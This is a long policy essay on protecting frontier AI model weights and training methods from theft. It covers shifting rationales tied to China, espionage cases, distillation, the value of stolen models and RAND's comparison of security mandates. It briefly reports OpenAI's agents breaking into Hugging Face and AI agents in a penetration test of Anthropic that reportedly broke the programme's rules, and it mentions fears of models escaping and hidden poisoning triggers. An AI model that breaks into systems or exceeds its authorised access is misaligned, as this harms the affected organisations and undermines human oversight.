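Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its lead, and he described theft as a kind of "export". But he wanted the lead so that America would have breathing room to impose strict standards on its own companies. He accepted that testing requirements might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary.

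By its March 2025 filing, Anthropic was justifying lab security mainly as a way to protect America's AI lead over China. It still mentioned misuse, but it worried more that theft would undermine the export controls on chips, which it thought were "doubling" the appeal of American models to thieves. Anthropic also reported that its newest model had become worryingly better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, and that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about biological weapons even when the person asking was clearly malicious. But it used these findings to argue for government testing of models, not for lab security.

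Other organisations changed their emphasis in a similar way:

| Who | Main reason in 2023 or 2024 | Main reason in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A stolen model could soon help someone carry out a large biological attack | A stolen model would undo the export controls on chips |
| CNAS | A dangerous model is hard to stop from spreading once it exists | American data centres are pointless if adversaries can steal the models |
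| Gladstone AI | A thief could use a model as a weapon, or a lab could lose control of one | The United States has no lead until its labs are secure |

### January and February 2025

President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which opened the 2025 consultation, said Biden's order had hampered innovation with "burdensome government requirements" and asked for ideas to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance".

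The White House's list of suggested topics for public comments on its AI Action Plan had 19 entries. Export controls had their own entry, while risk shared one with regulation and governance. Security against attacks on models appeared in brackets under data privacy, and the list didn't mention model theft. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) described the plan as a step towards "securing and advancing American AI dominance". Respondents had at most 15 pages, so it made sense for anyone who wanted these officials to care about lab security to begin with America's lead in AI.

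Meanwhile, DeepSeek had released R1. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), its low price, together with the training cost DeepSeek had reported for an earlier model, sent technology stocks plunging. People immediately disagreed about what this meant for export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers who were short of chips had learned to use them more efficiently. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, Amodei argued that the controls were working, since DeepSeek's model compared poorly with the best American ones when adjusted for release date.

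In May 2025, the House Select Committee on China presented DeepSeek's R1 as a wake-up call in *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institutes*, and listed the possible theft of American technology through distillation among the dangers. The committee had earlier accused DeepSeek staff of infiltrating American models, which a Chinese embassy spokesman called "groundless". By then, according to The Washington Times (2025), the House Judiciary Committee was looking for ways to stop spies from stealing model weights, and one of its members, Darrell Issa, used DeepSeek as his example.

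DeepSeek is a weak example for this purpose, because a company that can get close to the best American models without their weights has less need to steal them. The better argument from R1 is that China clearly had engineers who could make good use of anything its spies stole.

### New beliefs or new readers?

Anthropic may have changed its mind about which danger was greater, or it may have held much the same views throughout and chosen the reason most likely to persuade its readers.

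Amodei's interest in China must have begun before R1. His essay on DeepSeek, reproduced in part in the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, opens by recalling that he had argued for stronger chip controls a few weeks earlier. He did so in an article with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. He therefore held this view before the consultation began, though by then Trump had won the election and it was clear that his administration would be the next audience.

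There is better evidence that Anthropic was still worried about misuse. In an interview that Lawfare posted on 5 February 2025, the day before the consultation notice came out, Amodei discussed bioweapons, distillation and espionage together. In May, two months after the filing, Anthropic described its new protections for model weights as a defence against non-state attackers. These would have been an odd thing to build first if it had come to see China as the only serious problem. This isn't conclusive, because a lab may start with the attackers it can stop.

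In 2023 Amodei wanted labs to be required to meet security standards, but in 2025 Anthropic asked for purchasing incentives while describing the theft of even one model as a threat to national policy. If the company had become more worried about theft, it should have asked for tougher rules. Its weaker request is what we would expect from a company that thought officials would reject new burdens.

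Amodei had also chosen his arguments for his audience before. In 2023 he told the senators that existential risk was so abstract and distant that it was hard to make policy about, and that it might be best to approach it through nearer dangers. He was open about this, and it is not dishonest to give people the true reason they are most likely to act on.

A change of audience, then, explains Anthropic's shift better than a change of belief does. That may not be true of everyone. Many members of Congress had shown little interest in model weights before R1, and R1 probably did change what they believed. The Harrises' 2025 report followed a year of interviews with people who told them alarming things about Chinese spying. Internal memos would be better evidence of what people believed than published texts, which are written for an audience.

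### What the new reason changes

A terrorist group needs the finished weights, because it lacks the cluster of chips to use a stolen training method. A Chinese lab has chips and engineers, so it might prefer the method. Someone worried about bioterrorism can therefore concentrate on guarding the weights, while someone worried about China has to guard training methods too.

The level of security needed also rises, from SL3 against criminals to SL4 or SL5 against the Chinese security services. The two fears still overlap, because a state could steal a model and then lose it to someone worse.

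Competition with China also makes lab security part of export control. Suppose a lab trains a model for three months on 50,000 chips that Chinese companies aren't allowed to buy. If a spy copies the model, China gets the result of that computing without importing any chips, so poor lab security undermines the controls as much as smuggling does.

American officials have acted on this more consistently for chips than for weights. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies renting restricted chips in other countries. The limit is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same rule formally rescinded President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. Biden's rule would have restricted exports of the most advanced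 closed models' weights as well as chips.

Loss of control mostly dropped out of the case for lab security. In 2023 Amodei wanted tests for whether a system could escape. Anthropic's 2025 requests on lab security covered loss of control only in part of a proposed study of highly agentic models. This follows from the new focus on competition with China, which makes slowing down look like surrender, even though it can be a good idea when the danger is losing control.

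Views of open models changed most. In 2023 Amodei listed "uncontrolled release" alongside cybertheft as a way a dangerous model could get out. Defenders of openness objected, including Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who complained about policymakers who "discuss AI weights like munitions rather than a medium", according to VentureBeat. By July 2025 the Trump administration wanted the world to use American open models instead of Chinese ones. The Institute for Security and Technology saw a tension between this aim and guarding American AI, but the aim is coherent if the administration believes that winning users is worth more than what it gives away.

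Amodei's position on open models kept more of the earlier concern with catastrophe. In July 2026, after Moonshot released its open model Kimi K3, he denied that Anthropic wanted to ban open models and called for testing, as Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic’s Amodei rejects open model ban, calls for testing*. Testing for dangerous abilities makes sense if you fear misuse, whichever country the model comes from.

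### Catastrophe returns in 2026

In the first half of 2026, Washington talked about theft almost entirely as a matter of competition. In February, OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models and was using new methods to disguise its attempts, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). In April, the committee held a hearing on China's campaign "to steal America's AI edge". Its senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, pressed witnesses about distillation, according to the House Select Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026).

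On 22 July the director of the White House science office said that Moonshot may have used a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale, and had trained on advanced systems it wasn't authorised to obtain. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) treated distillation and intellectual property theft as parts of the same Chinese effort to catch up.

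Then OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September lawmakers from both parties demanded information about the breach. An Associated Press story, published by Business Standard as *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), described them as worried about existential risk. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, a pause that would make no sense to someone mainly worried about China.

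On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Consumer Reports, wrote to Senate leaders. They said the summer's incidents showed that advanced AI posed catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks, and asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. Their letter doesn't mention China or stolen weights. The catastrophe they had in mind was a model escaping by itself, so their argument supports containing models much more directly than keeping spies out.

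Khanna's letters of 30 September asked five companies about attempts to steal their weights and cited both catastrophe and competition with China. He wrote that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a click, as Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Combining the two reasons is sensible because the harm depends on who steals the weights. A lab protected only against criminals would have addressed the worse of Khanna's two outcomes but would still be vulnerable to the likelier thief.

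Khanna sits on a committee on competition with China, so his decision to write about humanity as well suggests that the incidents had changed what politicians thought worth saying. But according to Alper, President Trump repeatedly played down the warnings and stressed the need to stay ahead of China.

### China guards its own models

China's government has made similar arguments about its own technology. Dawn's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in early 2025 the government told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because it feared they would reveal confidential information. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards whom they had met. RAND's highest level of protection for algorithmic insights also includes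 travel restrictions.

In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had discussed limits on overseas access to the country's best models with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance (carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*). One anonymous source said officials had talked at a meeting about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, but it was not known whether this would come into force. Two sources also said Chinese officials feared Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China.

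The ministry published firmer proposals on 16 October. It wanted to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk (2026) explains that a large model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of these conditions:

- Training it took at least 10^26 computing operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
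- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or training efficiency.

ChinaTalk thought that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the computing threshold, which matches the one in Biden's 2023 order, and that only four had reached two trillion parameters. The ranking condition could cover many more models because the draft doesn't name a ranking body.

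The licence would cover source code, architecture and training methods as well as weights, as one would expect from a government worried about competitors. It wouldn't cover technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk noted gives companies a reason to release large models before the rule becomes final. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) adds that the ministry has suggested automatic licences for some open-source releases.

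Most of these measures were not yet law on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the new restrictions as a proposal. Exporters have, however, had to register relevant deals since 16 October. The new restrictions are aimed more at a model's owner than at someone who steals it. They could stop a Chinese founder from selling his company's methods to an American buyer, but they wouldn't make the company's servers harder to hack.

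The ministry called the revision routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). But analysts in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that China used to depend on foreign technology but now exports its own, and has to prevent core technologies from leaving the country.

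Beijing is also worried about misuse. The draft would ban exports of AI tools that generate malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). In November Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had since released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities. Tencent's chief AI scientist expected models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, to become strong enough to do real harm.

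Alibaba also kept the weights of its newest flagship model private. If other Chinese companies do the same, Americans will have fewer free Chinese models to download, and American intelligence agencies will have more reason to steal the private ones.

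## Disputed question: how likely is theft, and what would it cost?

Aschenbrenner and the Harrises think that China will steal leading American models unless government steps in, and that the theft could decide who ends up ahead in AI. Sceptics mostly accept that spies are trying. They doubt that the spies have got much, or think a stolen model loses its value too quickly to justify remaking an industry.

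### Known cases

The public knows of few thefts of model weights by hostile actors, as Alper noted in a Reuters story at the end of September 2026. RAND had counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two, by 2024. The espionage cases made public since then mostly involve insiders, who took or allegedly wanted know-how.

On 30 September OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers the following week. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept private conversations, and that OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer data. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google* cites a later New York Times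 report that his computer held recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say they have no evidence that he worked for a foreign government.

Key4biz also mentions a Google employee with ties to China who took more than 2,000 confidential files about the company's data centre network. He is probably the engineer whose indictment Aschenbrenner described in 2024. A member of Google's security team said suspected "honey traps", in which a spy seduces or befriends an employee, had nearly doubled in a year, and many targeted staff in the AI division. The investigation drew on court records and more than 20 interviews. It found spies from Russia, the Gulf states and rival companies as well as China, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026).

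Official figures don't help much in estimating how likely theft is. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency counted about 2,900 attempts by foreigners to get sensitive information or technology in the 2025 fiscal year, about 7% more than the year before. But this count covers companies and universities with security clearances, in every field, and includes attempts that failed.

Labs are behaving as if the threat were serious. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November, according to figures from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs published in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. The company was growing very quickly, so some of the rise may be ordinary expansion. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence about such threats, as saying that big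 technology companies are targets "in the same way" as countries.

The best public evidence about a lab's defences comes from Anthropic, which pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral reported that it had broken in. Its researchers had failed for several days. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached salary data, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, but not source code or model weights. Some of the messages were about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia's summary of The Washington Post's report.

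Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the federal government, and Marc Andreessen sits on its board, so it benefits from an alarming result. Anthropic confirmed the break-in but said Cathedral had exaggerated the danger to national security and broken the programme's rules. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, called the finding serious.

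### Asking the companies

In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sought better information from the labs by sending nine questions to nine AI companies, with answers due by 20 May. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that they asked how each company vets and monitors staff with privileged access, how many Chinese nationals it employs, and how many of them have access to model weights. According to Senator Banks's office (2026), they also asked whether the companies could stop Chinese agents from stealing their models and whether they had policies for telling the government about threats.

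Khanna's letters of 30 September went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their model weights, and for details of the companies' defences. He wrote that a country's security and economic prospects had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. The companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment and don't appear to have published answers to either set of letters.

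Khanna asked the more useful question, because a list of attempted thefts would at least show how often people try and how far they get, whereas the number of Chinese nationals at a lab is almost no evidence of theft. But the list would include only the attempts that the labs noticed.

### Why silence proves little

A theft of model weights could go unnoticed or unreported, because copying the files leaves the originals in place. A foreign intelligence service that got the weights would want to keep the theft secret so that the lab didn't fix the security flaw. A lab that discovered the theft would have to weigh the damage to its reputation before disclosing it, and reputation matters to a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic filed to do in October. Government agencies that learned of a theft through spying would probably classify it.

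The number of known cases also depends on how many people look for them. The Trump administration disbanded a joint strike force of the Justice and Commerce departments that pursued technology theft and export violations and had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. But the White House says counterintelligence arrests rose by 42% in 2025, so enforcement in general may not have weakened.

The less likely a theft is to become public, the less reassuring it is that none has been reported. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 44% if the public would hear about such a theft one time in five, and to about 9% if the public would hear nine times in ten. Most of the well-resourced state attacks that RAND's interviewees knew about had stayed secret, which suggests that the lower detection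 rate is closer to the truth.

The lack of reported thefts is better evidence against some kinds of theft than others. If a Chinese company had stolen an American model and published it as its own, the owner could download the copy, compare the weights and complain publicly. No American lab seems to have done so, which makes it unlikely that stolen weights are circulating openly. But this is very weak evidence about whether an intelligence service is keeping a copy for its own hackers.

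The same uncertainty should make supporters of state involvement more careful. In the weekly newsletter *AI #192*, thezvi observes that friendly hackers have carried out most of the important intrusions so far. He expects this to change, and it may already have. But the Harrises' claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab goes well beyond the public evidence.

### How much does China want the weights?

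Andrew Lohn, who leads a Georgetown University team that studies AI and cybersecurity, told the US-China commission on 30 April 2026 that China's reasons for stealing AI had been limited until recently but were growing (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). He said the best models had begun to give their owners an advantage in hacking, and because Anthropic hadn't released Mythos to the public, China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. He added that AI companies had accumulated thousands of software flaws that their models had found and nobody had yet fixed.

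That backlog of unfixed flaws may be a more tempting target than the model. A thief could use it without any AI chips, and it is a small file, so limits on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a terabyte of weights wouldn't protect it.

Lohn also gave reasons China might hold back from stealing American models. He thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable system at any cost, while China is trying to get its cheap, adequate models used as widely as possible. China's internet filters block American AI services, and as of April the government had discouraged companies from buying American chips they were allowed to buy. Chinese officials may worry that foreign models carry their makers' political views or hidden triggers. Lohn pointed out that a leak of Anthropic's code in spring 2026 had revealed a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product.

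He concluded that China's incentives were mixed. This describes the motive better than either camp usually does, but the reasons for caution apply mainly to Chinese businesses relying on an American model. An army that wants to break into foreign networks has less reason to care whether the model was trained to discuss Taiwan from an American point of view.

### What a stolen model would buy

How much a stolen model would help a Chinese lab depends mostly on how long the lab would otherwise take to match it. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American ones. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that works on risks from AI, the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier.

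Suppose a spy copies the best American model on the day the lab finishes it, and both countries otherwise keep improving at a steady pace. The lag in this table is how many months the best model available to China is behind the best American one.

| Months after the theft | No theft | One theft | A new theft every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
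| 9 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 1 |

One theft eliminates China's lag for a day and halves its average lag over six and a half months, after which China would have built an equally good model anyway. Under these assumptions, sceptics are right that a single stolen model has only temporary value. A spy who can keep stealing is far more valuable to China, and finding one matters more to a lab than the loss of a single model, because the spy would let China stay about a month behind indefinitely without paying to train any of the models.

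The value of a stolen model can also be expressed in chips. Researchers estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, since the United States has roughly 16 times as much. 80,000 Hours reports an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation closes about half that gap, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. If that is right, stealing a model would close the remaining six and a half months and briefly help China about as much as another fourfold increase in chips.

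A few extra months with a stolen model probably aren't decisive for ordinary business, such as writing software or answering customers, but they can be for hacking, because defenders need time. Suppose a new model can find flaws that take the world six months to fix, and a rival would match the model after five. The rival would have one month to exploit the flaws without theft, but six if it stole the model on the first day. Lohn explains that such delays in fixing flaws are realistic because some systems can't be shut down easily, and new patches occasionally crash computers.

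The five-month figure comes from a joint report of November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China. The committees wrote that an American developer had tested the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu and found that it could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They concluded that China was no longer safely six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity. Five months is close to six, but the comparison matters because Zhipu gave its model away.

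Zhipu's release also limits what a terrorist group would gain from stealing an American model, since the group could wait a few months and download something similar for free. Theft would become more valuable if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, which Beijing's proposed export controls might cause some of them to do.

Aschenbrenner worries most about automated AI research. If AI systems did fit a decade of progress into a year, as he expects, a lag of six and a half months would equal more than five years of progress at the old pace. A model stolen at that moment could do research for the thief, so its value might grow instead of fading. But the thief would be running it on a sixteenth of the computing power, and the American lab would have the same model and soon a better one. Theft wouldn't obviously put China ahead, but it could prevent the United States from pulling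 away, which would be a serious loss if the lead was supposed to allow time for safety work.

All of this depends on estimates of the gap, and they have several weaknesses:

- They compare released models, while a spy would go for an unreleased one. If a lab uses its best model internally for three months before release, stealing it would be worth nine and a half months rather than six and a half.
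- Chinese labs may train their models to do well on well-known tests, or on the outputs of American models that do well on them. Their scores could then overstate how useful the models are.
- An average over dozens of tests hides big differences between subjects.
- The people who publish the numbers have causes to support. 80,000 Hours uses the gap to argue that China couldn't keep up without American help. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI adviser, used his figure of six to nine months to argue that every month counted.

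The agreement between several sources on roughly half a year is some comfort, though they may all be reading the same tests.

### The rest of the leak

How common theft is depends partly on whether distillation counts. The September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA described large-scale campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, about nine times the total Anthropic had earlier reported for several Chinese labs together. American law may not treat distillation as theft. Lohn told the commission that it was unclear whether the laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibited it.

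Distillation weakens the case for spending heavily on securing the weights, because a lab that guarded them perfectly could still lose about half of its lead to rivals that train on its models' outputs. In October, researchers at the security firm Xint reported that a flaw at OpenAI had let them move reasoning from one model to another. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) explains that this could have made copying cheaper.

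But the two kinds of copying are also substitutes. If American labs managed to stop distillation, the lag would grow towards 13 months, and stealing the weights would save China twice as much time as it does now. A government crackdown on distillation would therefore give spies a stronger reason to steal the weights. A thief who had the weights could also distil from them privately, without an account that a lab could close.

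Leaked know-how is a bigger problem for people who want to guard only the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack for algorithmic insights. These include all the main ways to steal weights, plus six that matter mainly because people can pass on an idea in words. Hidden microphones are on the list. For example, someone listening to an executive meeting in OpenAI's conference room could not get the weights that way, but might hear that a training method failed, which could save a rival months of expensive experiments.

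The 20 experts behind the list thought that even an amateur with $1,000 could use some of the methods, such as exploiting exposed passwords, tricking staff and approaching former employees. These methods rely on the defender's mistakes and need little skill. The Cathedral break-in fits this pattern, since its agents entered through ordinary office software. The experts rated the methods around May 2025, before AI agents could do much of this work, so attacks that looked hard for amateurs then may be easier now.

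Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their five security levels for insights on the levels for weights, so a lab at level 4 for insights also needs level 4 security for its weights. They think most labs could reach the first two levels quickly with ordinary good practice, but reaching the top two would probably change how researchers work and might require government help.

They don't estimate what the theft of an insight would cost, which would be very hard to do. Some ideas stay valuable for years, others only for the few weeks before a competitor finds the same thing. A thief without the chips to use an idea could still sell it. Because a lab can reuse a stolen method in later models, the gain wouldn't fade after six and a half months as it does in the table. This supports stronger security at labs in general but weakens the case for any law that protects only the weights.

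### What would settle the dispute

Confidential incident reports would best show how often theft happens. Labs could report every serious attempt to a government office, which could publish only totals, such as how many attempts reached the systems that hold the weights. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency already does something like this for companies with security clearances. Lohn suggested that CISA might be able to require breach reports from AI companies without a new law, much as the Transportation Security Administration has issued cybersecurity rules for pipelines and railways. Ten serious attempts a year with none successful would support the sceptics, but the totals would leave out undetected thefts.

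American intelligence agencies may know about some of those thieves because they spy on the people who would receive the stolen models. The House committees received classified briefings for their November report, which has a classified annex. Officials could publish a short assessment of whether any foreign government has obtained a frontier model's weights, and how confident they are, without revealing how they know. An administration that wanted to avoid new rules might keep an awkward finding classified, so it would help if members of both parties could read the full assessment and say whether the published version was fair.

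Penetration tests would show how hard theft is. Cathedral's test was useful but informal, and because it didn't reach the weights, it's unclear whether they were well protected or whether the agents ran out of time or permission. A better test would have several teams try to copy a harmless file, the same size as the weights, from the place where the lab keeps them. Each team would have a budget that matches one of RAND's attacker classes. The testers should have nothing to sell to the lab or the government. If teams with $1 million failed at every lab and teams with $10 million usually succeeded, that would settle whether labs can protect themselves against criminals, and the debate about states could start from an estimate of what theft costs.

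## Disputed question: would mandates make labs safer than voluntary measures?

Even if tests showed that spies could easily steal a model, a security law would be worth having only if it made labs harder to steal from. Nobody has regulated AI labs for long enough to know whether one would. But the United States has imposed security rules on power companies, hospitals and defence contractors for years, and a 2025 RAND report by Mitch and colleagues examines how those rules have worked.

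The paper reviews American regimes ranging from nuclear power stations to card payments. It counts seven, though its overview table lists eight. It also draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, held between January and March 2025. The timing was poor because a new administration had just arrived and some federal experts were reluctant to talk. Few of the interviewees were current lab employees.

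The study's biggest weakness is that little public data exists on how secure the regulated firms are. Mitch and colleagues therefore drew no firm conclusion about which approach produces the best security. Their evidence is much better on whether firms followed the rules than on whether the rules kept attackers out.

They concluded that a regime needs four things:

- An organisation in charge that has legal authority, money and expertise.
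- Clear security requirements.
- A way to check that firms meet them.
- Consequences for firms that don't.

Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and gaps in security were more common.

### Power companies and hospitals

The electricity industry tried voluntary rules first. In 1965 a failure in Ontario cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. In response, the industry created the body now called NERC, which ran voluntary reliability standards. Some companies didn't fully follow the standards, and NERC couldn't enforce them. NERC itself asked Congress for that authority and got it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

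This is the closest thing in the study to a before-and-after test, and it suggests that voluntary standards weren't enough. It is weaker evidence about security. In 2019 government auditors found that the mandatory cybersecurity standards, which the industry still helped to write, didn't fully cover recognised best practice.

Power companies also had more reason than labs to cooperate voluntarily, because one company's failure can black out its neighbours. If a spy steals OpenAI's best model, Google's servers keep running, although Google may face a stronger Chinese competitor. If voluntary standards fell short even among power companies, they will probably fall short among AI labs too.

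Health care shows that firms can widely ignore a legal duty. HIPAA, a 1996 law, requires more than a million health care providers, insurers and related organisations to protect patients' records. In the early years the health department relied mainly on the organisations' assessments of themselves and rarely audited one without a complaint or a breach. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60 people, or about one for every 17,000 organisations, while complaints and breaches rose substantially.

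The Pentagon's contracts required companies to follow cybersecurity rules but let them certify their own compliance. Audits in 2019 found that some didn't even use multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Many contractors now have to pass an outside assessment.

The hospitals were bound by statute and the contractors by contract, and both neglected their duties when nobody was checking. So a voluntary scheme with real inspections could improve security more than a law that lets labs assess their own compliance. The advantage of a law that requires inspections is that a lab can't refuse them when they become inconvenient.

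Frontier AI labs should be much easier to inspect than hospitals because there are only about five of them, so sixty investigators would allow twelve for each lab.

Mandates can also become outdated or lapse. By 2020 the Department of Homeland Security hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants in more than ten years, and some plants thought it was no longer relevant. Congress then let the legal authority for the chemical security programme expire in 2023, so officials can no longer enforce its rules.

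### RAND's ratings

Mitch and colleagues designed three schemes for AI labs and compared them with a fourth option, in which labs regulate themselves with government help. They scored how well each option avoids burdening the industry, and the last column here converts those scores into levels of burden.

| Option | Who has to take part | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
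| A law, enforced by a new institute | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Government approval for federal use | Labs that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Labs that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are the team's judgements, informed by the case studies but not calculated from them. Some follow almost automatically from the design, since a law that binds every developer will cover more labs than a voluntary scheme. The team is also slightly inconsistent about the burden of industry certification, which it rates as light in its summary and moderate in its later comparison.

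The law's "high" rating for security assumes that officials would set a demanding standard. In RAND's sketch, the law would aim at roughly SL3 and SL4, while the scheme for federal use would require the equivalent of SL5 when a model handles secret data. So a lab whose model analysed top secret intelligence would need stronger protection than a lab whose model could help a terrorist make a weapon. The law gets the better rating partly because it covers both labs.

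The proposed fines could also be too low to make a large lab comply. They would start at $100,000 for offences such as late incident reports and at $10 million for wilful negligence, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the problem continued. The team suggests capping the total at a percentage of annual revenue, such as 2%. A lab with $10 billion in revenue would then pay at most $200 million, less than the $300 million security programme in the earlier examples, so it could save money by breaking the law. The regulator's power to halt training would be a much stronger threat, because the lab would fall behind its competitors.

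A regulator would also need standards to enforce. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 security measures that RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards. Several important measures had no detailed standard in any of the five, including monitoring how people and software interact with the weights and regularly trying to steal the weights as a test. NIST could fill these gaps, but its usual process is slow. A law passed before NIST finished would either leave out important measures or require every lab to follow preliminary standards.

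The team sees one real advantage in industry certification. Labs that helped write the rules are more likely to take them seriously, whereas firms often treat government rules as a checklist. But certificates can be misleading. When researchers tested the scanners that check whether businesses handle payment cards securely, some missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses got certified.

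A private scheme also needs to give labs a reason to join. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models, which is worth much more to a lab than a good reputation. But because this protection covers misuse by customers, it wouldn't itself encourage labs to prevent theft. The certifiers would have to require good security for certification, and they might be lenient if they competed for the labs' business.

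Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one option, because they think the choice depends on how dangerous the models become. Two officials who agree with every rating in the table could therefore choose different options if they expect different levels of danger.

### What labs have done without a law

The labs' record on voluntary measures is mixed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on how they would test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks, including through information security. Four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies in December 2025. At least eight of the twenty companies had therefore not yet met a commitment that only required publishing a document. The twelve that had published policies did include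 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models are among the most attractive to spies.

Some of these policies changed what labs did. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 after concluding that it couldn't rule out its newest model helping someone develop biological weapons. Google adopted stronger security after finding that a Gemini model was close to being able to help users carry out damaging cyberattacks. No law required either change, which makes them the best examples for the view that voluntary commitments work.

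But each lab chose its own threshold, decided when a model had reached it and judged which protections were good enough. Google DeepMind could therefore choose SL2 even for some very dangerous models. A lab that doubts the danger can set even weaker requirements. Mitch and colleagues point out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called fears about advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous".

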